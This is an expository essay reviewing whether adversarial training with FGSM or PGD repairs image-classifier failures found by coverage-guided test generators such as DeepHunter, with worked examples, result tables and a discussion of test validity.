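# Does adversarial training repair the failures that other test generators find?

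## Background: two ways of finding failures and one way of repairing them

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make that network fail. Machine-learning researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, such as images that look unchanged to a person but that the network mislabels. Meanwhile, software engineers were building test generators, programs that create new inputs to find ones a network gets wrong. Many do this by rotating, blurring or brightening ordinary pictures. An engineer who has found such failures may well try adversarial training, since it has a good record of making networks more robust. Whether it helps depends on how the test generator and adversarial training each alter images.

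### Finding failures with gradients

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. The network's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the output is. It is close to zero when the correct label $y$ gets a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

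We can use the same calculation to find how the loss would change if the weights stayed fixed and each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel. Anyone who has the weights can compute it quickly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into an attack that needs a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

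$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any one pixel, a measure called $\ell_\infty$ distance.

Three pixels are enough to see it work. Take a linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 3)$ and bias $b = -1$. It computes the score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive, $-1$ if it is negative. The seed, meaning the correctly labelled input from which the attack starts, is $x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3)$ with label $y = +1$. Its score is $1.0 - 0.6 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.3$, so the classifier gets it right by a small margin. With the logistic loss $L = \log(1 + e^{-ys})$, the gradient with respect to the input is

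$$\nabla_x L = \frac{-y}{1 + e^{ys}}\, w \approx -0.426 \times (2, -1, 3) \approx (-0.85,\ 0.43,\ -1.28).$$

The signs are $(-1, +1, -1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the altered image is $(0.4, 0.7, 0.2)$, and its score is $0.8 - 0.7 + 0.6 - 1 = -0.3$. The loss rises from about 0.55 to 0.85, and the prediction flips.

The score fell by 0.6, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. No other change within the radius could have lowered it further, because FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Tiny changes can do so much damage in real images because their effects add up across many pixels. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so with the same $\varepsilon$ and the same average absolute weight, the score would move by about 157, although no pixel would change by more than 0.1.

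Deep networks are not linear, so the slope at the seed is only a rough guide to the loss a full $\varepsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With step size $\alpha$ and a set $S$ of allowed changes, the update is

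$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, the operation that brings a point back into the allowed region if the step has carried it out. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance this is plain clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, and the gradient pushes it down every time. It goes to 0.46, then 0.42, then to 0.38, and the projection puts it back at 0.40. Implementations usually begin from a random point inside the allowed region instead of from the seed itself.

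### Adversarial training as a repair

Mądry and colleagues also wrote down what training against such attacks should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $S$ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD afresh against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels.

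If the worst-case loss for an image is small, no change in $S$ can fool the network on that image, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. But PGD only searches for the maximum loss and might miss it. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained against PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients, and they expected attacks without gradients to be weaker. This evidence applies only to changes inside $S$, and they called richer notions of visual similarity an important direction for later work.

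From the start, adversarial training reduced the failures it trained on but did not eliminate them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with FGSM examples that they regenerated as the weights changed. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control experiment, they trained instead with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, and the error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2%. Training on the noise gave almost no protection against FGSM, even though both kinds of change had the same radius. The later PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

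In software engineering, a programmer who finds a fault edits the faulty lines, but a neural network has no such lines because its behaviour comes from weights learned from data. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepXplore* that a single randomly picked input could execute all of a network's program code while activating less than a tenth of its neurons. The way to change the network's behaviour is therefore to change the data and train again. Pei and colleagues offered early evidence that this works, with accuracy gains of up to 3% after retraining on the tests their tool had generated.

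In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) spelled out the analogy, in which the model corresponds to the program, the training set to the initial test suite, a misclassification to a bug, and adversarial training to the bug fix. They also doubted how far the analogy holds, because programs behave in discrete steps and networks behave continuously. That doubt matters for repair as well as testing. A programmer who corrects a faulty branch can usually tell which inputs pass through it, but retraining changes all the weights together, and nobody can tell from the new weights which failures are gone.

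### Finding failures with coverage

Testers of ordinary software often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Pei and colleagues proposed a counterpart for networks. A neuron counts as activated by an input if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

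$$\mathrm{NC}(T, t) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

In a toy network of eight neurons, an image that activates five of them has a coverage of 5/8. A second image that activates one more neuron raises the total coverage to 6/8. Testers hope that inputs which activate neurons for the first time, or in new combinations, will reveal behaviour that earlier tests missed.

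*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses coverage to steer a fuzzer, a program that keeps altering inputs at random and builds on the promising results. It remains a common baseline. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), for example, builds its framework on a modified version of DeepHunter.

DeepHunter starts from a pool of seed images that the network classifies correctly, grouped into batches so that the network can process many at once. It picks a batch at random, with a preference for those it has used least. It applies one change from a preset list, at a random strength, to each image it draws from the batch. Four changes alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four are geometric (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). A later paper, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues,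 2022), describes the tool with a ninth change, to the values of some individual pixels. An image can accumulate changes over several rounds, but only one of them may be geometric, because two or more often make the image meaningless.

A distance rule then discards images that have changed too much. If only a small fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels differ, they may differ by any amount; otherwise, every pixel must change by less than $255\beta$ brightness levels, where 255 is the full range. For example, if $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a 784-pixel digit could have up to 15 pixels changed by any amount, or all of them changed by less than 51 levels. DeepHunter applies any rotation or shift to the seed before measuring this distance, so the rotation or shift doesn't count towards the limit. Yan and colleagues observe that even the limit on pixel values is looser than the usual radius in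 gradient-based attacks.

DeepHunter runs the network on each image that passes the rule. If the network misclassifies the image, DeepHunter records it as a failing test and keeps it out of the pool. If the network classifies it correctly, the image joins a new batch, which enters the pool only if it raises coverage. Coverage therefore determines only which correctly classified images are changed again, and so how far changes can accumulate. Xie and colleagues found that on ResNet-20, a network for CIFAR-10, the search guided by neuron coverage stopped finding new coverage after 24 batches and produced no failing tests, since a single small change was rarely enough to cause a misclassification. Finer-grained coverage measures yielded between 6,100 and 7,900 failing tests on the same network.

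Deciding whether a new image is misclassified requires a correct label, and nobody has labelled the image. Generators of this type therefore copy the label from the seed. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that this relies on the assumption that a minor alteration leaves the label correct. A test is valid if the assumption holds, meaning that people still recognise the image as belonging to the task and to its label.

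*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and links a dip in publications in 2021 to growing scepticism about whether coverage measures are reliable. An image that the network misclassifies is still a failure, even if the measure that guided the search to it is unreliable.

### Other generators, and the question

Some attacks, such as the well-known Square Attack, search the perturbation set without gradients by repeatedly querying the network and observing its outputs. Fixed image corruptions apply effects such as fog, blur or altered brightness at preset strengths, with no feedback from the network. Generators built on generative models alter an image's latent code, a compressed representation of it, and use the model to turn the result back into pixels. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents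 a recent tool of this kind, which moves a seed's latent code in directions set by examples of other classes. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a general shift in the field towards generative methods.

These families overlap somewhat. DeepXplore is designed to increase neuron coverage, but it uses gradients to search for inputs on which several similar networks disagree. Some changes made by coverage-guided generators also fall within the perturbation set of adversarial training. Yang and colleagues set the radius of their gradient-based attacks at 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of the full pixel range for MNIST. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 10/255 stays within the CIFAR-10 limit. Moving a white digit one pixel to the side far exceeds the MNIST limit, because some pixels change from black to white, which is the full range.

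The min-max argument therefore gives some reason to expect a repair for small changes in pixel values, and none for a shift or a rotation. Yan and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, put the matter to experiment, and a fair test needs a definite quantity to measure. Let $F$ be the valid failing tests that a generator has produced against a network with weights $\theta_0$, without following the gradient of the loss. Adversarial training with FGSM or PGD examples of radius $\varepsilon$ turns those weights into $\theta_1$. The repair rate is the share of the old failures that the retrained network gets right:

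$$R = \frac{\big|\{(x', y) \in F : f_{\theta_1}(x') = y\}\big|}{|F|}$$

How large is $R$? When the same generator runs again on the retrained network, from seeds not used in the retraining, does it find valid failures less often, and does accuracy on unaltered images stay as high?

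## The experiments that tested the question directly

Yan and colleagues mainly studied whether neuron coverage is related to a network's quality. Repair was one of their four questions, and they report the results for it in a single table. They tested eight image classifiers: three small LeNet-family networks for MNIST's handwritten digits, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10's photographs, and three convolutional networks for SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The SVHN networks are called SADL-1 to SADL-3, after the earlier testing project that designed them.

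They retrained each network in two ways. For coverage-guided retraining, they mixed generated tests into the original training data in the same proportions as earlier papers. For adversarial training, they ran PGD with the settings of Mądry and colleagues. They then measured the accuracy of all sixteen retrained networks on clean images, images from DeepHunter and images from PGD.

In a separate comparison, they had DeepHunter and PGD each generate 1,000 images against every original network. Between 61.7% and 94.4% of DeepHunter's images fooled the network they were made for, against 88.7% to 100% of PGD's. The two methods also changed the images by very different amounts. On the digits, the most-altered pixel in a DeepHunter image moved by 0.96 to 0.99 on average, where 1 is the whole range from black to white. PGD moved it by 0.3. On the house numbers the figures were about 0.7 and 0.031,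 so DeepHunter's largest change was more than twenty times PGD's. (For CIFAR-10 the reported DeepHunter average is above 3, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1. Presumably those images had already been rescaled for the network.)

Yan and colleagues attribute the large distances to DeepHunter's geometric changes, which can move many pixels a long way without changing an image's meaning. They concede that $\ell_\infty$ distance is a poor measure for such images. The distances still show that a typical DeepHunter image was far from the perturbation set that PGD training covers.

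### What PGD training did

The table gives accuracy in per cent after each treatment, with the change from the original network in brackets.

| Network | Coverage-guided retraining: clean | DeepHunter | PGD | PGD training: clean | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 98.7 (+0.1) | 90.3 (+2.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 97.6 (−1.1) | 91.3 (+3.4) | 19.2 (+19.2) |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 98.7 (+0.1) | 90.1 (+2.3) | 0.0 (0.0) | 96.9 (−1.7) | 88.9 (+1.1) | 9.6 (+9.6) |
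| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 98.7 (−0.3) | 91.0 (+1.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | 97.0 (−2.0) | 90.1 (+0.2) | 30.5 (+30.3) |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 10.0 (−82.8) | 9.9 (−47.4) | 10.0 (+8.8) | 87.8 (−5.0) | 55.9 (−1.4) | 40.9 (+39.7) |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 75.4 (−16.4) | 60.5 (+1.4) | 0.1 (+0.1) | 86.7 (−5.0) | 57.5 (−1.7) | 36.6 (+36.6) |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | 94.0 (+4.3) | 83.0 (+6.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 85.8 (−3.9) | 71.3 (−4.8) | 46.6 (+46.6) |
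| SADL-2 (SVHN) | 91.6 (+3.8) | 77.7 (+5.9) | 0.1 (+0.1) | 81.7 (−6.1) | 66.7 (−4.8) | 44.6 (+44.6) |
| SADL-3 (SVHN) | 94.3 (+1.7) | 84.5 (+5.1) | 1.1 (+1.1) | 87.7 (−4.9) | 74.1 (−5.2) | 50.6 (+50.6) |

PGD training raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN from almost nothing to between 37% and 51%. But the same networks did slightly worse on DeepHunter's images, where the two CIFAR-10 networks lost 1.4 and 1.7 points and the three SVHN networks lost 4.8, 4.8 and 5.2. Only the three MNIST networks improved, by 3.4, 1.1 and 0.2 points. On average, the eight networks lost 1.7 points.

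On SVHN, the networks made between a sixth and a quarter more errors on DeepHunter's images after PGD training than before. The training also lowered their accuracy on clean images by 3.9 to 6.1 points, so some of the extra errors may come from a general loss of accuracy that has little to do with DeepHunter.

The gains on MNIST look less encouraging beside the last column. The LeNets reached only 9.6%, 19.2% and 30.5% under PGD, far below the 89% or more that Mądry and colleagues achieved on MNIST. Something limited the training, perhaps the small size of the networks, and Yan and colleagues note that adversarial training is hard to get to converge. So the only networks that improved on DeepHunter's images were those on which PGD training had worked least well. Ranking all eight networks by their gain against PGD nearly reverses their ranking on DeepHunter's images. This pattern is suggestive,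 but the ranking also sorts the networks by dataset, and with two or three networks per dataset we can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of PGD training.

These changes in accuracy are not repair rates. A network can fix some old failures while it breaks images that it used to classify correctly, and the table records only the balance. If $a$ is the original accuracy on a fixed set of DeepHunter images, $R$ the repair rate and $B$ the share of previously correct images that the retrained network gets wrong, then the change in accuracy is

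$$\Delta = (1-a)\,R - a\,B.$$

SADL-1 started at about 76% accuracy and lost 4.8 points. It may have repaired none of its failures and broken 6% of the images it used to get right, or it may equally have repaired 30% of its failures and broken 16% of the rest. LeNet-1 started at about 88% and gained 3.4 of the 12.1 points available, so it repaired at least 28% of its failures, and more if it also broke anything. The net change is enough for an engineer who cares about overall accuracy, but showing that particular failures are gone requires $R$ itself, which the table doesn't contain.

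### What coverage-guided retraining did

The opposite treatment gave no protection against PGD. Seven of the eight networks ended with between 0% and 1.1% accuracy on PGD's images. The exception was VGG-16, with 10%, but its apparent gain of 8.8 points is an artefact. After retraining, it scored about 10% on everything, including clean images, which is the score for always giving the same answer when there are ten equally common classes. PGD can't lower that score, because the network ignores its input and changing the image doesn't change the answer.

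Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the large changes in DeepHunter's images, which made it hard for the retraining to converge. ResNet-20 had a milder version of the same problem, losing 16.4 points on clean images and gaining 1.4 on DeepHunter's.

For networks other than VGG-16, coverage-guided retraining improved accuracy on DeepHunter's images by 1.1 to 6.9 points. The largest gains were on SVHN, where clean accuracy also rose by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so part of the improvement probably comes from the networks becoming better at reading house numbers in general.

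Yan and colleagues conclude that each kind of retraining helps only against images altered in the way it trained on. Their results support the claim that the benefits don't transfer, since neither kind gained more than a few points on the other's images. The benefit on its own kind of image was much larger for PGD training, which gained tens of points, than for coverage-guided retraining, which gained only a few.

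One likely reason is the amount of training. For another of their questions, the researchers added 2,500 images to a training set and noted that this was more than the DeepXplore and SADL papers had added. The repair experiment reused the proportions from those papers, so it presumably added fewer than 2,500 images to training sets of at least 50,000. The comparison is therefore between a small supplement and training data that changes at every step, and we can learn little from it about how well coverage-guided retraining works on a larger scale.

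### Which DeepHunter images?

Yan and colleagues' figures seem inconsistent, which affects how far we can rely on them. When they compared the two methods as attacks, the original LeNet-1 misclassified 92.5% of DeepHunter's images. In the retraining table, LeNet-1 has 90.3% accuracy on DeepHunter's images after a gain of 2.37 points, so the original network must have had about 88% accuracy, or a 12% error rate. The same subtraction gives error rates of 43% for VGG-16 and 24% for SADL-1, compared with 94.4% and 61.7% in the earlier comparison. Every network shows a gap of this kind.

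The two sets of results cannot come from the same images. The decimals also suggest this, because accuracy on 1,000 images can only be a multiple of 0.1%, but the retraining results include values such as 9.89% and 84.47%. Unless these values are averages over several sets, the test set did not contain 1,000 images.

The retraining table may cover every image that DeepHunter produced, including the many that the network still classified correctly. That would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that one small change is seldom enough to cause a misclassification. If so, most of the images were never failures, and retraining that repaired a good share of the real failures would still change the total by only a few points. Testing only the failures would have answered the question much more directly.

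It is also unclear which tool made the tests for coverage-guided retraining. Yan and colleagues name DeepXplore and SADL when they describe the design, although SADL is primarily a measure of how far an input departs from the training data. But they attribute the collapse of VGG-16 to images generated by DeepHunter. This matters because DeepXplore changes images in quite different ways from DeepHunter, such as by adding black rectangles. If the retraining images came from DeepXplore and the test images from DeepHunter, the gains of a few points would reflect transfer from one generator to another, and we would have no measurement of how well DeepHunter's tests repair DeepHunter's failures.

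They also don't state whether they kept the retraining tests apart from the test set. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* why this matters. In ordinary software, a developer can rerun a failing test after the fix, and a pass is good evidence that the fix worked. A neural network tends to memorise what it trains on, so a pass on a retraining test may only show that the network has learned that image. Any overlap would have inflated the measured gains from coverage-guided retraining, which were small anyway. It wouldn't have affected the results for the PGD-trained networks, because they weren't trained on DeepHunter's images.

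The table also pools all the kinds of change that DeepHunter makes, so PGD training might well have helped with noise and hurt with rotation, with the two effects cancelling out. The results have no error bars, although Yan and colleagues trained several versions of the networks that converged poorly and got similar results.

These gaps prevent a precise answer, but they don't reverse the finding. All eight networks show at most a small improvement after PGD training, and only a strange choice of images would hide a large repair in every one of them. Researchers who want a precise answer can start from the code, which the team archived as *DNNTesting/CovTesting* (2020). The archive is only 5.2 megabytes, too small to hold the weights of a VGG-16, so checking the numbers from it alone would require retraining at least some of the networks.

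### The replication

Yang and colleagues repeated the study two years later, adding a dataset, larger networks and a second gradient-based method, FGSM. They confirmed that coverage-guided generation is less effective than gradient-based attacks, and again found that gradient-based retraining does not repair the failures DeepHunter uncovers.

Yang and colleagues also tested a possible reason for this. Yan and colleagues had written only that the two methods perturb images differently. Yang and colleagues proposed more specifically that gradient-based attacks make differentiable changes, while DeepHunter can also make non-differentiable ones. A change is differentiable if the altered pixels vary smoothly, so that a gradient can pass back through the operation. If the non-differentiable changes were the obstacle, adversarial training should do better against DeepHunter without them. They therefore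 split DeepHunter into a differentiable half and a non-differentiable half.

Two of their hypotheses address this question. For hypothesis 5, on gradient-based retraining against DeepHunter's tests, they report $p = 0.024$, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Hypothesis 6 concerned the split between differentiable and non-differentiable changes, and they found no advantage for the differentiable ones. They concluded that adversarial training with gradient-based methods cannot repair DeepHunter's failures, even when DeepHunter makes only differentiable changes, and called for more research on defences.

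The text gives no effect sizes for either hypothesis, a serious omission for anyone deciding whether to retrain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. It depends on how consistent the results are as well as how large. If eight networks each improve by 0.2 points, a sign test, which counts only how many went up and how many went down, gives $p = 2/2^8 \approx 0.008$. It gives the same value if each improves by 40 points. So $p = 0.024$ could come from an effect too small to matter in practice or from one large enough to settle the question.

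The result for the split is even harder to interpret, because a test can miss a difference that exists. With eight networks, an advantage for the differentiable half in seven of them would give $p \approx 0.07$ on the same sign test, which most researchers would report as no significant advantage. Even if the two halves fare equally, adversarial training could be repairing neither of them or a third of each, so the actual repair rates are needed to support the conclusion that the failures "cannot be repaired".

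I would not take the split as a test of distance, either.

Sharply raising a photograph's contrast is a differentiable change, but it can alter pixel values by far more than the radius of the gradient-based attacks. A differentiable change can therefore lie as far outside the perturbation set as a rotation does. The replication is evidence against differentiability as the explanation, but the size of the changes could still explain the result.

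### Later evidence

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with PGD or FGSM retraining. Part of the reason is that the vast majority of papers on fuzzing neural networks, as Wang and colleagues point out, test their tools only on ordinarily trained networks. Those papers therefore don't show how adversarial training would change the number of failures.

Wang and colleagues ran such a case study, comparing their gradient-based tool, CLOVER, with ADAPT, a coverage-based tool, and RobOT, which chooses tests by their loss. On ordinary networks, CLOVER generated 2.5 times as many tests as ADAPT and 3.6 times as many as RobOT. On adversarially trained networks, the ratios were 2.1 and 9.2. By these ratios, ADAPT generated about 1.4 times as many tests as RobOT on the ordinary networks and more than four times as many on the adversarially trained ones.

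We would expect this if adversarial training hampers a loss-driven search much more than a coverage-driven one. The evidence is indirect, since we can't tell from the ratios between tools how far the number of failures fell for any of them, and the ratios may be inexact because they come from averages. Still, it agrees with the earlier experiments.

Retraining on the generated tests themselves has produced much better results. Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks for four datasets on failures found by their modified DeepHunter, which applied changes such as brightness, contrast, fog, rain and motion blur. They then tested each network on failures from searches guided by other coverage measures. Accuracy on these failures rose from 2.7% to 89.4% on MNIST, from 7.1% to 68.6% on SVHN, from 1.1% to 77.9% on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and from 0.4% to 85.4% on CIFAR-100.

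These gains of 61.5 to 86.8 points are not directly comparable with the 1 to 7 points in Yan and colleagues' study, because the starting error rates differed. A test set made up almost entirely of failures leaves room for a gain of more than 90 points, while LeNet-1 had room for only 12. Dividing each gain by the initial errors gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, coverage-guided retraining removed a net 3% to 29% of the errors in seven of the 2020 networks, and 66% to 89% in the 2026 experiments.

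The quantity of data probably explains much of the large gap that remains. Vekariya and colleagues generated 163,327 failing tests for MNIST and 923,289 for CIFAR-100, whereas the earlier experiment seems to have added fewer than 2,500 images. Variety mattered too. When they used a seed-selection method from an older tool, TensorFuzz, the CIFAR-100 failures came from only about a tenth of the available seeds, and the retrained network lost 42.8 points of clean accuracy. With a method that spread the changes over nearly all the seeds, clean accuracy rose by 3.4 points. The network was again a VGG-16, so the collapse in 2020 may have been due as much to a narrow set of retraining images as to the size of the changes.

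However, the new figures are probably too high. Searches guided by different coverage measures all started from the same pool of test-set images, so a network could be retrained on one altered version of a traffic sign and tested on another version of the same sign. The check on clean accuracy has a similar weakness, because it used the unaltered originals of images that the network had just trained on in altered form. Results on fresh seeds would very likely be lower, but they are unlikely to fall to the 2020 level.

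Vekariya and colleagues did not try PGD training, so their study does not test the finding that its benefits do not extend to failures found by other generators. Their results do weaken the case that no retraining could repair DeepHunter-style failures, because the retrained networks improved substantially on tests they had not seen. The problem more likely lies in the images that PGD supplies than in retraining itself.

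## Checking the failing tests before retraining

A batch of failing tests usually includes images that don't reveal a fault in the network. Some have become unrecognisable, and others now show a different digit or object, which the network may have named correctly. Retraining on these images with their old labels trains the network to make mistakes, and counting them as failures makes a good repair look poor. Before retraining, it is therefore worth checking first whether people still see the labelled digit or object, then how far each image is from its seed, and then which changes caused the failures.

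### Do people still see what the label says?

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured the two parts of validity separately: whether people can confidently give an image one of the task's labels, and whether that label matches the seed image's label. If a generator changes a 5 until everyone reads it as a 1, the image is still a recognisable digit, but the label it inherited from the seed is wrong.

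Five generators each made 100 failing tests from MNIST's handwritten digits and 100 from SVHN's house numbers, always starting from an image of a 5. Two people labelled each image as a digit or "not a digit". The whole study, which also covered some photographs of pizza, involved 220 people. The percentages below leave out images on which the two people disagreed, which were rare for MNIST but made up 24% to 32% of the house numbers. "Label kept" is a percentage of the recognisable images.

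| Generator | What it does to the image | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: recognisable | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes the light or adds patches | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Alters the latent code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters the early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
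| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit from altered curves | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of valid tests, which is 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 for DLFuzz's house numbers. A retrained network that classified every image in that batch exactly as people do would have a repair rate of only 48%, because no careful reader would give the other images their labels. For Sinvad's house numbers, the same network's repair rate would be 8%.

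The 50% for DLFuzz is odd, since faint noise can hardly change the shape of a digit. People may have struggled to read even the original house numbers, which are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits. A repeat of this check should include some unaltered seeds, to measure how often people disagree with the labels before a generator changes the images.

Riccio and Tonella traced the unrecognisable images to different causes. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost completely white or black. Pixel-changing tools often limit only the size of each change, or set no limit, so several permitted changes can add up to a ruined image. A limit on the total distance from the seed would help. DeepJanus did well on MNIST because it describes images with curves, which fit handwritten digits accurately but photographed house numbers badly. Tools built on generative models often made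 convincing images of the wrong class.

The five tools do not include DeepHunter. The closest evidence on its changes to pixel values comes from *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,574 CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness or contrast, added frost, or JPEG compression. People gave 80.7% of them the same label as the original. But they saw each image for at most 200 milliseconds, so they probably missed some valid ones. They also only had to say whether the image showed a car, so a cat that had come to look like a ship would have passed. The set contained no rotations or shifts, so it leaves half of DeepHunter's changes unexamined.

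The share of valid tests also depends heavily on the dataset, so an engineer can't safely reuse a figure from another one. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, asked 364 people about failing tests from several generative models. With one diffusion model, 65 of 71 pizza images were recognisable and kept their label, but only 4 of 95 house-number images, generated with a larger search step, did.

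### Checking a large batch

Vekariya and colleagues generated 163,327 failing MNIST tests, too many to inspect by hand, but a random sample is enough to estimate the share that are valid. If 80% of 200 sampled tests are valid, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200} \approx 0.055$, or 5.5 percentage points. The sample doesn't show which of the remaining tests are invalid, and automatic filters are unreliable at identifying them.

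Riccio and Tonella tried two filters based on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild ordinary training images. Autoencoders therefore rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Neither filter checks an image's label. The filters agreed with people on 78% of images overall, but on DeepXplore's MNIST images, one filter rejected 65 of the 75 that people recognised and accepted all 18 that people didn't recognise. Many of the rejected digits simply had a background that wasn't fully black.

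More recent screening has the same weakness. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) first screened generated images by the classifier's confidence and by their similarity to a reference image. People then reviewed the images that passed, in batches of about 25, and accepted between 44% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset and settings.

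A better approach divides the work between people and a classifier. In the method of Ghobari and colleagues, a person labels a small part of the batch as valid or invalid. A simple classifier learns from those labels, using 13 measures of how much each image resembles its original. It sorts the images it is confident about, sends some of the others to the person, and learns again from the new labels. On average, combining the measures was 4.6 to 15 percentage points more accurate than using a threshold on either of two single measures.

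The amount of labelling people had to do varied a lot. Only 54.2% of the photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial rain, fog or snow were valid, and people had to label 19.5% of the batch to reach 96% accuracy. They had to label 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images to reach the same accuracy. Those accuracies count the hand-labelled images as correct, so the classifier was wrong about nearly 8% of the CIFAR-10 images it sorted by itself. That error rate is probably acceptable for retraining data, but I would have people check every test used to measure the repair.

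### Does a harder search produce worse tests?

A high failure rate can be a sign that the test images are unnatural. Mzoughi and colleagues compared four generators and found that those exposing more failures tended to make less natural images. They measured naturalness with LPIPS, the distance between the features that another network extracts from the original and altered images, not with human ratings. Sinvad achieved a failure rate of 100% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, partly by producing plain black images. The pattern is weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where AdvGAN found failures for 99.1% of seeds and also had the best naturalness score. DeepHunter had the worst naturalness score of the four on MNIST but the best on both sets of photographs in the study.

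Aiming for more neuron coverage doesn't solve the problem. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added an objective to PGD and another gradient-based attack to activate more neurons. They produced 2,095 test suites, each starting from 100 images. As they gave this objective more weight, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

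They then looked for correlations across networks, attacks and activation thresholds. Higher coverage correlated strongly with more failures in only 2 of 64 results, and with more natural images in only 1. Coverage correlated negatively with failures in 33 results and with naturalness in 44. Most of the correlations with failures were weak, so coverage looks closer to useless than harmful for finding failures. The evidence on naturalness is more consistent, but it too comes from automatic scores. These results apply only loosely to DeepHunter, which uses coverage to choose which images to change further but doesn't optimise the pixels to increase it.

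Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a coverage-guided tool for self-driving software. Many detailed driving scenes had turned completely white but were still labeled with the steering angles of the original scenes. Anyone who looked through the batch for ten minutes would have noticed these images.

### How far is the test from its seed?

For a valid test, the next thing to measure is the size of the change compared with the radius of adversarial training. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightening all of them by 0.2 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.2. A common training radius for such images is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the brightened image lies

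$$\frac{0.2}{8/255} \approx 6.4$$

times the radius from its seed. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, is

$$\sqrt{3072 \times 0.2^2} \approx 11.1.$$

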